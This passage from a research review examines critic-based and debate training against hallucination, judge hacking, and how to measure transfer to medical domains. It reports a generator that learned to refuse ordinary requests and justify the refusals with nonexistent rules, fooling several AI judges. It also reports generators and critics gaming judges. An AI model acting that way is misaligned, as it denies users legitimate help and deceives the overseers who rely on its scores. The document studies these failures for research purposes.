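more than a wrong one. In the invented table above, this advantage is 0.47 with the fairly good judge. It falls to 0.07 when the generator fools the judge, but only to 0.23 when the critic does. A judge that rejects most answers can still teach accuracy if it rejects wrong answers more often. If the critic gets every answer rejected, a and b are both zero and the generator learns nothing.

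The starting conditions may explain why the two studies differ. According to Kenton and colleagues, Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When there are few real errors to find, a critic has more incentive to invent some. Wells and colleagues also used only one random seed for their comparison, so chance may account for some of the difference.

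### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies the oversight of AI, tested the contribution of each role in 2026 without training any model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then imitated the effect of training by favouring the solutions that the judge scored highly and the critiques that lowered those scores most. This is best-of-n selection: draw n samples and keep the one with the best score. If the N available solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping the one at rank k is

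(k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore selects more strongly for what the judge prefers, as further training would.

The main experiment used 28 problems in programming, ARC-AGI grid puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Claude solved them only some of the time. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. On the programming problems, favouring solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect and raised accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy in programming and the grid puzzles but lowered it in formal proofs. For those proofs, giving Claude more tokens for its own reasoning worked better than debate.

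In one programming example, a persuasive critique led the judge to the correct verdict with a false figure. The program used an incorrect formula for the average length of a random walk that has to visit every point on a branching network. A weak critique tried several small cases and reported that the formula matched each one, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique considered two points joined to a central starting point. It stated that the right answer was 4 moves, while the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one point, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other point takes three more moves on average.

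The studies disagree about whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. Arcadia Alignment found fixed critics sufficient on most questions. But best-of-n selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training can develop new habits that work across problems. A generator might learn to get past a fixed critic only after such training, as happened with biographies in RLAC. Arcadia Alignment's researchers acknowledge that they may have applied too little optimisation pressure, and do not rule out a benefit from training the critic.

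| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n selection |
| Tasks | Harder mathematics | Easier mathematics | Code, puzzles, formal proofs |
| Size | 3 runs without a critic, 4 with one | 1 random seed | 28 problems |
| Effect of a critic on answers | More accurate | More accurate with the weaker judge | More accurate overall |
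| Main weakness | Critic dominates without word limits | Judge rejects more right answers | No actual training |

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better judge could make the critic unnecessary for general requests, such as writing an essay, where a computer can't check the answer. The study used the large model gpt-oss-120b as its standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The smaller models then served as judges in training three generators, with no critic.

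Generators trained against small judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned near-maximum scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well.

Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 of the answers behind this apparent success and found that the generator based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests and add text that made each refusal look justified. The justifications referred to rules that did not exist, so the judge had in effect rewarded hallucination.

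The same strategy also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. The small generator scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' answers. That put it slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and well ahead of Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a generator trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on them with a related strategy. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about the refusals, but it still failed to detect them.

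Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers did not predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, at 87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet training against the two judges had opposite effects on the scores gpt-oss-120b gave. A fixed test contains few of the deceptive answers that a model keeps producing during training until one fools the judge.

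This complicates a suggestion by Brown-Cohen and Kenton for subjects without reference answers. They propose training with a small judge and using a more powerful one, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in that role, and its evaluations showed steady improvement. However, the small judges had been trained to imitate its reasoning, so they probably shared more of its weaknesses than an unrelated judge would. But the strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no such connection. A person who read a few dozen answers would have seen the problem.

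Strong judges do not guarantee that debaters learn useful habits, either. In Guan and Hou's failed experiment, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final subclaims, which were about passages they should have found easy. The much smaller debaters still settled into uninformative strategies.

### Does a critic slow the hacking or take it over?

In the experiments with a trained critic, training against an AI judge rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. In the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, the generator stopped imitating the judge and other participants. However, it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, and the critic learned its own tricks.

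Hacking by the generator is more harmful than hacking by the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that users see only the generator's first answer, so it is acceptable for a critic to exaggerate or even lie as long as the generator's answers improve. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues the strongest possible case whatever the facts. On this view, moving the hacking from the generator to the critic is an improvement, provided that the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The collapse without word limits shows that the judge may not.

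Using the same weights for both roles is also a risk, because the model that answers users has then practised misleading a judge while acting as the critic. Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and they leave the effects on deception and sycophancy to future work. Separate models would avoid this but would need twice the memory.

The argument for tolerating a dishonest critic is weaker for recalled facts. The mathematics judge could often check an objection itself, but a judge that can't verify when Emmy Noether emigrated may reject 1933 and 1923 equally often. The advantage a − b would then be close to zero, and training would barely favour the right year.

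Kenton and colleagues warn that, outside mathematics, persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones. The closest evidence on factual questions comes from untrained debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so it would have to rely on AI judges.

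## Do the gains carry over to domains the method was not trained on?

A developer who trains a model on biographies usually wants it to be accurate about drug doses and court rulings too. Better scores on other biographies are only weak evidence that it will be accurate in those domains. A test can differ from the training in five main ways, and what it shows about transfer depends on which of them apply. The examples in the table assume a model trained to write biographies, with Wikipedia as the validator.

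| What is new | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Questions | Biographies of other people |
| Dataset | Short questions about people, from a different collection |
| Subject area | Encyclopedia articles about diseases |
| Source of truth | Medical claims checked against current clinical guidelines |
| Task type | Summaries of patients' records |

Moving to a new domain usually changes several things at once. A hospital that used the model on patient records would change the subject, the source of truth and the task.

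### Unseen people, familiar biographies

RLAC trains a critic to find the weakest claim. Between training and testing, only the people the biographies were about changed. The biographies' length and form, the validator and the scoring tool stayed the same.

Testing RLAC on biographies of new people is a weak test of transfer because biographies have so much in common. A model that learned to leave out doubtful prizes and dates would make fewer errors about all the new people, but this wouldn't help it decide whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. RLAC's gain in factual precision is therefore good evidence about biographies of people on Wikipedia, but almost none about other domains.

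### From trivia to other question sets

VeriFY teaches a model to check its own answer and to decline to answer when two attempts disagree. Altinisik and colleagues trained it only on TriviaQA, then tested it on three other datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts, NQ-Open questions come from real Google searches, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time.

The table shows results for two of the eight models before and after training, as percentages of all questions. The models declined to answer the remaining questions. "About" marks a calculated figure.

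| Test | Gemma-2-9B, correct | Gemma-2-9B, wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.0 → 74.3 | 22.0 → 9.7 | 79.9 → 75.0 | 14.8 → 10.1 |
| HotpotQA | 37.0 → 30.2 | 46.7 → 23.7 | 32.2 → 30.4 | 32.4 → 30.2 |
| NQ-Open | 49.7 → 43.7 | 43.2 → 24.3 | 64.7 → 56.6 | 33.2 → 27.3 |
| FreshQA | 44.0 → about 38.4 | 44.0 → about 27.6 | 37.4 → 35.0 | 44.8 → 36.2 |

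For Gemma, much of the benefit carried over. Wrong answers fell by 56% on TriviaQA, 49% on HotpotQA, 44% on NQ-Open and 37% on FreshQA. But the new datasets also cost it more correct answers. Altinisik and colleagues measure this cost with

recall = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + questions that the original model got right and the trained one declines)

Gemma's recall was about 94% on TriviaQA, 81% on HotpotQA, 87% on NQ-Open and 88% on FreshQA. On HotpotQA, it withheld nearly a fifth of the answers it could have got right, and 44% of the answers it gave were still wrong.

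Llama did much worse. On NQ-Open, its correct answers fell by 8.1 points and its wrong answers by 5.9. Declining the same number of questions at random would have removed about nine points of correct answers and five points of wrong ones, so Llama had learned very little from the training about which of these questions to decline. Its starting score on NQ-Open is oddly high, well above the 50.1% of the larger Gemma-3-12B, so this comparison may be unusual. But Llama also lost almost as many correct answers as wrong ones on HotpotQA.

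VeriFY still transferred better than simple abstention training. With that method, Gemma's recall fell from 83% on TriviaQA to 42% on HotpotQA, apparently because the model had learned to abstain on questions that didn't resemble easy trivia. Repeated sampling, which needs no training, did almost as well as VeriFY on HotpotQA, with 79% recall and answers that were right as often as VeriFY's.

On FreshQA, a consistent answer may be out of date. If a model learned who held an office in 2023, it may give that name every time, even though someone else holds the office now.

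Caution can also transfer without any self-critique. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a method that trains a model through its internal activity instead of written checks. After training on TriviaQA, the model's hallucination rate on EntityQA, another set of factual questions, fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, and it still correctly answered over 95% of the questions it knew. The rate fell less, from 50.7% to 32.4%, when the model was trained on one part of TriviaQA and tested on another, so transfer to a new dataset isn't always harder than transfer within one. However, the identical starting rates on the two tests are suspicious, and one of them may be a mistake.

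All of these tests use short questions with a single answer. They show that a model can sometimes recognise its own guesses on a new set of questions, but not whether it would do so in a biography or a medical report.

### Biomedical training, general tests

Li and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the gains carry over to new subjects. Their method, MARCH, rewards a model when the numbers in its answer match those found by a blind check of the supplied documents. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions and another on general questions that require combining several documents, then gave both the same tests. If the biomedical version had learned something specific to medicine, it should have done much worse on general material.

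The figures are the percentages of answers that were consistent with the documents.

| Test | Untrained | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.3 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| RAGTruth, text from structured data | 48.7 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 63.3 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| FaithBench | 37.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 |
| Average of the four above | 55.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
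| FACTS Grounding | 57.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 |

The subject of the training questions made little difference. Both versions gained about 20 points on average across RAGTruth and FaithBench, and the biomedical version gained more on FACTS Grounding, which covers five areas including medicine, finance and law. The model seems to have learned to keep its answers close to its documents regardless of subject.

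The model was trained on questions, but it also improved at writing summaries and turning structured data into text. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two answers rose from 29.7% to about 52% after either kind of training. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, its FACTS Grounding score rose from 52.4% to about 64% with both training sets. This gain was smaller than Llama's but followed the same pattern.

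The size of these gains is less certain than their direction because Li and colleagues chose which saved version of the model to report by its scores on the tests themselves. This probably inflated the gains only a little. Training took about 150 steps on the biomedical questions and 280 on the general ones, which left only about 7 and 14 saved versions to choose from, respectively, so luck is unlikely to explain a 20-point gain.

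The grading may have inflated the gains more. For each test question, the trained model wrote eight answers, a large Qwen model judged each one, and the majority verdict counted. A user sees only one answer. If each answer is faithful 50% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the chance that at least five of eight are faithful rises from 36% to 81%, more than twice the 20-point improvement in single answers. The exaggeration is smaller when questions vary in difficulty, as real ones do. Li and colleagues also took baseline scores for RAGTruth and FaithBench from published results, which may have been graded differently.

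Their paper also contains conflicting figures. In a separate comparison of rewards, the biomedical version scores 58.7% on text from structured data but 72.7% elsewhere in the paper, and the untrained model scores 28.7% but 48.7% elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the blind check. On three sets of questions that require combining information from several documents, biomedical training with MARCH raised average accuracy from 19.3% to 35.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a general-purpose reward model raised it to 44.7%, and using both raised it to 49.6%. The untrained Llama was evidently a weak starting point that other training could improve too. Li and colleagues don't report how ordinary reinforcement learning affected the faithfulness tests.

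Finally, every task came with documents, so the results are evidence that faithfulness to a supplied text carries over to new subjects, but not that the model recalls facts better or would notice if a document was wrong.

### From mathematics to obscure facts

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a larger change of task, though without a critic. The researchers trained a small model only on mathematics, teaching it to state its confidence in each answer, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Its accuracy was extremely low, but its confidence matched that accuracy about as closely as the confidence of leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro matched theirs. A developer could use such confidence scores to make the model decline to answer when it is unsure.

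A model that is nearly always wrong can be well calibrated by always reporting low confidence. The researchers partly address this by also measuring whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and their method did well on that too. So a model may learn from mathematics when to be less confident and apply this to factual questions, even though it can't learn the facts that way.

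### What physicians found in medical answers

Medicine is a useful test case because its subject matter, sources and often its tasks differ from those used in training, and because a mistake can harm someone. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested seven general-purpose and four medically specialised models on seven tasks. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the specialised ones.

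The comparison is largely between small specialised models and much stronger general ones. The specialised models included some with 13 billion parameters, built on early Llama models, while the general ones included leading products from OpenAI and Google. Training on medical text didn't make up for weaker general ability, but this doesn't mean that it makes models worse.

Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events, and the rest to other problems such as gaps in knowledge. This is encouraging for critique, because a critic can check the order of events in an answer against the patient's record, though it can't check a fact that is missing from both the record and the critic's knowledge.

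However, physicians often disagree about what the errors are. In one part of the study, seven annotators with medical training read models' answers about 20 published cases. The overlap between their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the level of risk. Three of them reviewed the same timeline by GPT-4o and raised different objections. One said that it left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, another that it ignored the timing of two doctor's visits, and the third that it put findings at the wrong point. Leaving out the operation was not a false statement, but it was an important omission for the diagnosis.

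### Debate and critique in medicine

These results concern single models, and there is less evidence about whether debate or critique improves medical answers. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations. The sources differed too much in methods and definitions for the reviewers to combine the results.

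Debate can make a medical system look more reliable than it is. A hospital might let a group of models answer a question when they agree and refer it to a doctor when they don't. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that models agree more often on medical questions after consulting each other, but their agreement becomes less useful for deciding when to refer. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the question might never reach a doctor who would have caught the mistake.

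According to the same paper, earlier medical studies comparing teams of agents with strong single models had mixed results, though choosing an answer through peer review improved accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Jeong and colleagues report that their tool-using debate still performed well on two sets of medical questions when they changed the search tools and document collections, which is some evidence that the method carries over to new sources. But scoring against an answer key checks only the final choice, and a model can choose the right drug while giving a false reason for it.

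Kim and colleagues describe a test in which a model was given a finding that contradicted its diagnosis and asked to revise. Human evaluators found 41% fewer critical hallucinations in cases of childhood cancer. This tests whether a model can use a good objection, but in practice the critic would also have to find the contradiction, which is usually harder.

### How checks can fail in a medical case

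In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model recommended tetracycline for a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and had suspected Lyme disease. The right answer was amoxicillin, which is safe in pregnancy. Several kinds of check could miss this error.

**The critic may lack the knowledge.** Nothing in the patient's record contradicts tetracycline, so the critic has to know that the drug is unsuitable in pregnancy. A critic that learned to challenge prizes and dates in biographies has not practised this. A copy of the generator may also share its false belief about the drug. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a model to stay within what its original version knew, reports a related limitation, that the training can reinforce mistakes in the original knowledge.

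**The source may lack the facts.** Suppose the system retrieves a guideline for adults that recommends this type of antibiotic and doesn't mention pregnancy. The documents then support the wrong answer, which would pass a blind check like MARCH's. Debate wouldn't necessarily help. *BLUEmed* (2026), a paper on detecting clinical errors through debate, points out that debaters that share a knowledge base can make the same mistake. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses a broader check, which draws on retrieved medical knowledge when the reference source lacks the relevant facts. That works if the system recognises that they are missing, but here the guideline appears to answer the question, so nothing prompts a further search.

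**The checker may misread specialist claims.** In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a patient's notes record that she denies edema, and a model summarizes this as her denying leg swelling. They count this as a hallucination because edema is swelling that can affect any part of the body. A general-purpose checker might well treat the two terms as synonyms. A doctor could also defend the summary, since a patient with no edema anywhere has none in her legs.

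The opposite mistake is to report an error where two terms mean the same thing. To prevent this, the detector in *BLUEmed* must name the wrong term and its correction, and a rule overrides the detector if the two are synonyms. Such safeguards matter because general models have been poor at this work. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which language models were no better than laypeople at detecting medical hallucinations. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume a checker that works on biographies will also work on clinical notes.

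A model or detector learns how cautious to be from the error rate in its training domain, and that level of caution may not suit another domain. *HalluScan* (2026) set detectors' thresholds in one domain and applied them in others. Hallucinations appeared in 186 of 200 answers in its scientific domain, but in only 5 of 200 in its commonsense domain. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions.

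Even the high scores are not evidence of much skill, because a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.96 in the scientific domain, though only 0.05 in the commonsense one. In a hospital, flagging too many answers would overwhelm doctors with false alarms, while flagging too few would miss errors like the tetracycline one.

### Law and finance

The evidence on law and finance is even less direct. FACTS Grounding includes legal and financial documents, but Li and colleagues report only one overall score, so a large gain on medical documents could hide a small gain, or even a loss, on legal ones.

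MARCH's check on numbers should suit financial summaries, where a wrong revenue figure is an obvious risk. It is less suited to legal memos, which can get every date and paragraph number right but misstate what the court decided.

In both fields, the source may also be out of date. A company may have corrected its revenue figure after publishing the report the model read, or a higher court may have overturned the judgment the memo quotes. A critic with access only to the original document would approve both answers. Finding the error requires a newer source, or an expert who knows that one exists.

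## Which measurements would show that the gains hold in a new domain?

Suppose a developer has trained a model on biographies, using a critic that looked for false claims and Wikipedia as the validator. The model now makes fewer errors about people, and a hospital wants to use it to answer questions about medicines. Most existing transfer results concern trivia questions or supplied documents, so the hospital can't use them to predict how the model will perform, and the developer needs to test it on medicines. The numbers in the test below are invented for illustration unless a source is cited.

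### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The test starts with 1,000 short questions, such as what the highest safe daily dose of a drug is. Model A, the version before training, gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Model B, the trained version, gets 550 right and 150 wrong, and declines 300. B's precision is 79%, compared with 60% for A, but B gives 50 fewer correct answers.

Precision and coverage can each mislead on their own. A model that answered one question correctly and declined 999 would have perfect precision. To combine the two, the developer has to decide how much a wrong answer costs. Kalai and colleagues proposed giving one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Here t is how confident a model should be before it answers. A model with a probability p of being right earns on average

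p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 200 | −600 |
| B | 550 | 150 | 300 | 550 | 400 | 100 |

A scores higher than B when wrong answers carry no penalty, but B overtakes it once the penalty exceeds a fifth of a point. For drug doses, the hospital might want the model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident, which corresponds to a penalty of nine points per wrong answer. A then scores −3,000 and B −800, so both do worse than a model that declines every question and scores zero. Training has made the model much better, but not good enough for this use.

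The same flip occurs with real models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple consistency check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows percentages of all questions, and the percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

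| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The check improved the scores of all four models when each wrong answer lost a point, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four.

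Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, including the penalty for a wrong answer. The four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but they were still overconfident, since all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points without the consistency check. Real users rarely state a penalty, so the medicine test should include the questions with and without the rule.

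The developer also has to decide how to score a hedged answer such as "probably 40 milligrams". It is simpler to count it as an answer, and to tell the model how to abstain, than to count it as a partial abstention. Hedging is also a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. A rule that ignored every hedged answer would therefore discard many correct answers and keep most of the errors.

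Questions that leave out something important cause a similar problem. The right dose may depend on the patient's age, for example, and a model that answers without knowing the age has to guess it. In the same study, only 27 of 471 answers to such questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption. The medicine questions should therefore be complete, except for a few that deliberately omit a detail. For those, asking for the missing detail should count as a correct response.

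### What SimpleQA and FActScore can measure

SimpleQA is easy to grade because each question has one short answer. It could show whether training on biographies has improved the model's recall of other facts. But Kalai and colleagues note that developers often report plain accuracy on it, against its creators' intentions. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gets over three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains.

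SimpleQA's questions and answers are also public, so a newer model may have seen them in training, and a model with web search may find them online. AA-Omniscience tests models without search, but it also uses short questions. Neither test can show whether a model will invent facts in a long answer, such as a side effect in a page of medical advice.

FActScore suits longer texts. It splits a text into separate claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. It measures precision, so the developer also has to count the correct claims to see whether the model has started to write less. For medicines, the developer would have to replace Wikipedia with official product information. That would in effect create a new instrument, and FActScore's accuracy on biographies is weak evidence of the new instrument's accuracy on drug interactions. A developer who used FActScore for the training rewards, as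 in RLAC, also needs a different checker for the test.

A developer can adapt existing tests instead of writing every question from scratch. Adding a scoring rule and the option to decline turns a set of medical exam questions into a test of abstention. If the questions are multiple choice, removing the answer choices helps, because a patient asking about a dose doesn't supply four possible answers.

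### Rare facts, recent facts and a new source

The choice of questions can decide the result. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear many times in their training text, so a test on paracetamol and aspirin would probably show few errors before training and few after it. The developer should divide the questions into groups and report each one separately:

- **Common facts**, such as the usual dose of a widely used painkiller.
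- **Rare facts**, such as an interaction that only one official document describes.
- **Recent facts**, such as a safety warning issued after the model's training ended.
- **Unanswerable questions**, such as the dose of a drug that doesn't exist.

A model without search should usually decline the recent and unanswerable questions. If the trained model declines more of these but answers the common ones as often as before, it has learned something useful about its own limits. If refusals rise equally in every group, it has only become more cautious.

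Rarity doesn't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues point out that real references to books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models often invent false ones. They suggest that language models are a poor way to store such information compared with a database. If the hospital wants citations in its answers, the test needs to check them separately.

The reference answers should come from a source that wasn't used in training, such as a drug regulator's current product information. If Wikipedia were the standard again, the developer couldn't tell whether the model had become more accurate or had learned what Wikipedia tends to include. The developer should also record the date of each source, because a correct answer may become wrong when the regulator changes its advice.

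### A checker that is worse at medicine

The second part of the test uses longer answers, each containing about 20 claims about a medicine. People can't check all of these, so a model compares each claim with the product information and flags the ones it considers false. It makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its false-flag rate is the share of true claims that it flags. The share of claims it flags overall is then

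observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

where the true rate is the share of claims that are really false. Suppose that on biographies the checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%.

| Situation | Claims that are false | Sensitivity | Claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| The model has improved | 12% | 80% | 14% |
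| Only the checker has changed | 20% | 50% | 14% |

If the checker catches only half of the false claims about medicines, a model that is as inaccurate as ever will seem to have improved. The flagged share would fall from the original 20% on biographies to 14% on medicines, and someone comparing the two scores could conclude that training had worked.

Also testing the untrained model on medicines removes most of this problem, because the weaker checker then affects both scores. But the weaker checker still hides part of any real gain, because the observed gain equals the true gain multiplied by the checker's sensitivity minus its false-flag rate. If the true fall is eight points, the better checker measures six and the weaker one measures 3.6.

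Training can also change how well the checker works. A model trained against a checker may learn to write vaguer claims or make errors that the checker misses. If the checker's sensitivity is 80% on the untrained model's answers and 50% on the trained model's, the table's last row describes a false improvement within a single domain. Comparing the two models with the same checker wouldn't reveal that the improvement is false.

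### Correcting the checker with expert labels

If the developer knows both of the checker's error rates, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

With the biography checker, an observed rate of 14% is corrected to (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 12%. The formula comes from disease screening, where tests miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The paper estimates a judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample and calculates an interval that allows for the uncertainty in both that sample and the one the AI judges.

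The correction can be badly wrong if its error rates come from a different domain. The medicine checker's sensitivity is 50%, so its 14% corrects to (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45 = 20%. A developer who reused the biography figures would get 12% and would think the correction had confirmed the improvement. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the new answers contain a different share of errors, but only if the checker's error rates on true claims and on false claims stay the same, and these may well change in a new subject.

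Experts therefore need to label a random sample of the answers about medicines. One way to use their labels is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions. For a share of false claims, it works like this:

1. The checker reads 5,000 claims and flags 14% of them.
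2. Pharmacists label 300 other claims, drawn at random from the same model's answers, and find that 19% are false.
3. The checker reads the same 300 claims and flags 13%, which is six points too few.
4. The developer adds those six points to the 14% and gets an estimate of 20%.

The labelled sample measures how far the checker's errors shift the result, so the developer doesn't need to know why the checker is wrong. If the claims are independent, the 95% interval is about 4.3 points either side of the estimate. The pharmacists' labels alone would give 4.5 points, so a checker that misses half of the errors narrows the interval very little. With the better checker, the margin would be about 3.4 points.

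A poor checker can make the interval wider than the expert labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that adjusts the weight given to the checker's verdicts, so it is almost never worse than ignoring them. In the example, it would reduce the margin from 4.3 to about 3.9 points.

The labels have to cover the untrained model too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one labelled sample between two models can reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. After correction with shared error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded any advantage for it. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ ranked them correctly but overestimated Gemma's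 lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor. In the biology example, the judge accepted right answers only about nine percentage points more often than wrong ones for Gemma, so no correction can get much information from its verdicts.

A developer who hopes to avoid expert labels altogether could score an answer by comparing it with the answers of several other models, as Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024) do in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*. They give more weight to models that disagree with deliberately false statements, such as that watermelon seeds are poisonous. They also subtract points when an answer resembles what these models say about similar but different questions, because the resemblance suggests a vague answer or a common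 misconception. Scoring 1,000 answers costs less than 30 cents, while a human evaluator costs over $16 an hour.

However, their proof assumes that each model is equally expert on every question, and that the models' errors are linked to those of the model under test only through the best answer. Models trained on similar text often share errors. If they all wrongly answer that a drug is safe in pregnancy, this method will reward the mistake. The method could help find answers for pharmacists to check, but it can't replace pharmacists in an unfamiliar domain.

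### Comparisons that could explain the gain away

Even a real improvement on medicines might not come from the critic. Four comparisons test the main alternatives.

| Compare the trained model with | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model before training | The model was already this accurate |
| Voting with equal computation | Extra computation would have done as much |
| Retrieval without debate | The documents did the work |
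| Abstention alone | The model only says less |

All versions should answer the same questions, with the same instructions and access to the same sources. The untrained model should also have a well-written prompt.

The computation that a baseline must match depends on when the critic works. If a debate runs each time the model answers a question, the developer should compare it with a vote that uses as many tokens. For a long answer, the vote could keep only the claims that appear in most of nine separate answers. If the critic worked only during training, the trained model answers as quickly as the untrained one. The developer should then also train a copy with the same computation and lookups but no critic. Wu and colleagues made this comparison with FactTune.

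For the retrieval comparison, one model reads the same product information as the debaters and answers alone. This comparison matters most if the hospital's system will have documents anyway, because a critic that helps a model without documents may add nothing once the model has them.

Abstention alone is probably the hardest baseline to beat. The consistency check on SimpleQA cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions without training or a critic. Telling the models that abstaining would earn half a point also helped. According to Kalai and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 on a scale that deducts a point for each wrong answer, even without the consistency check.

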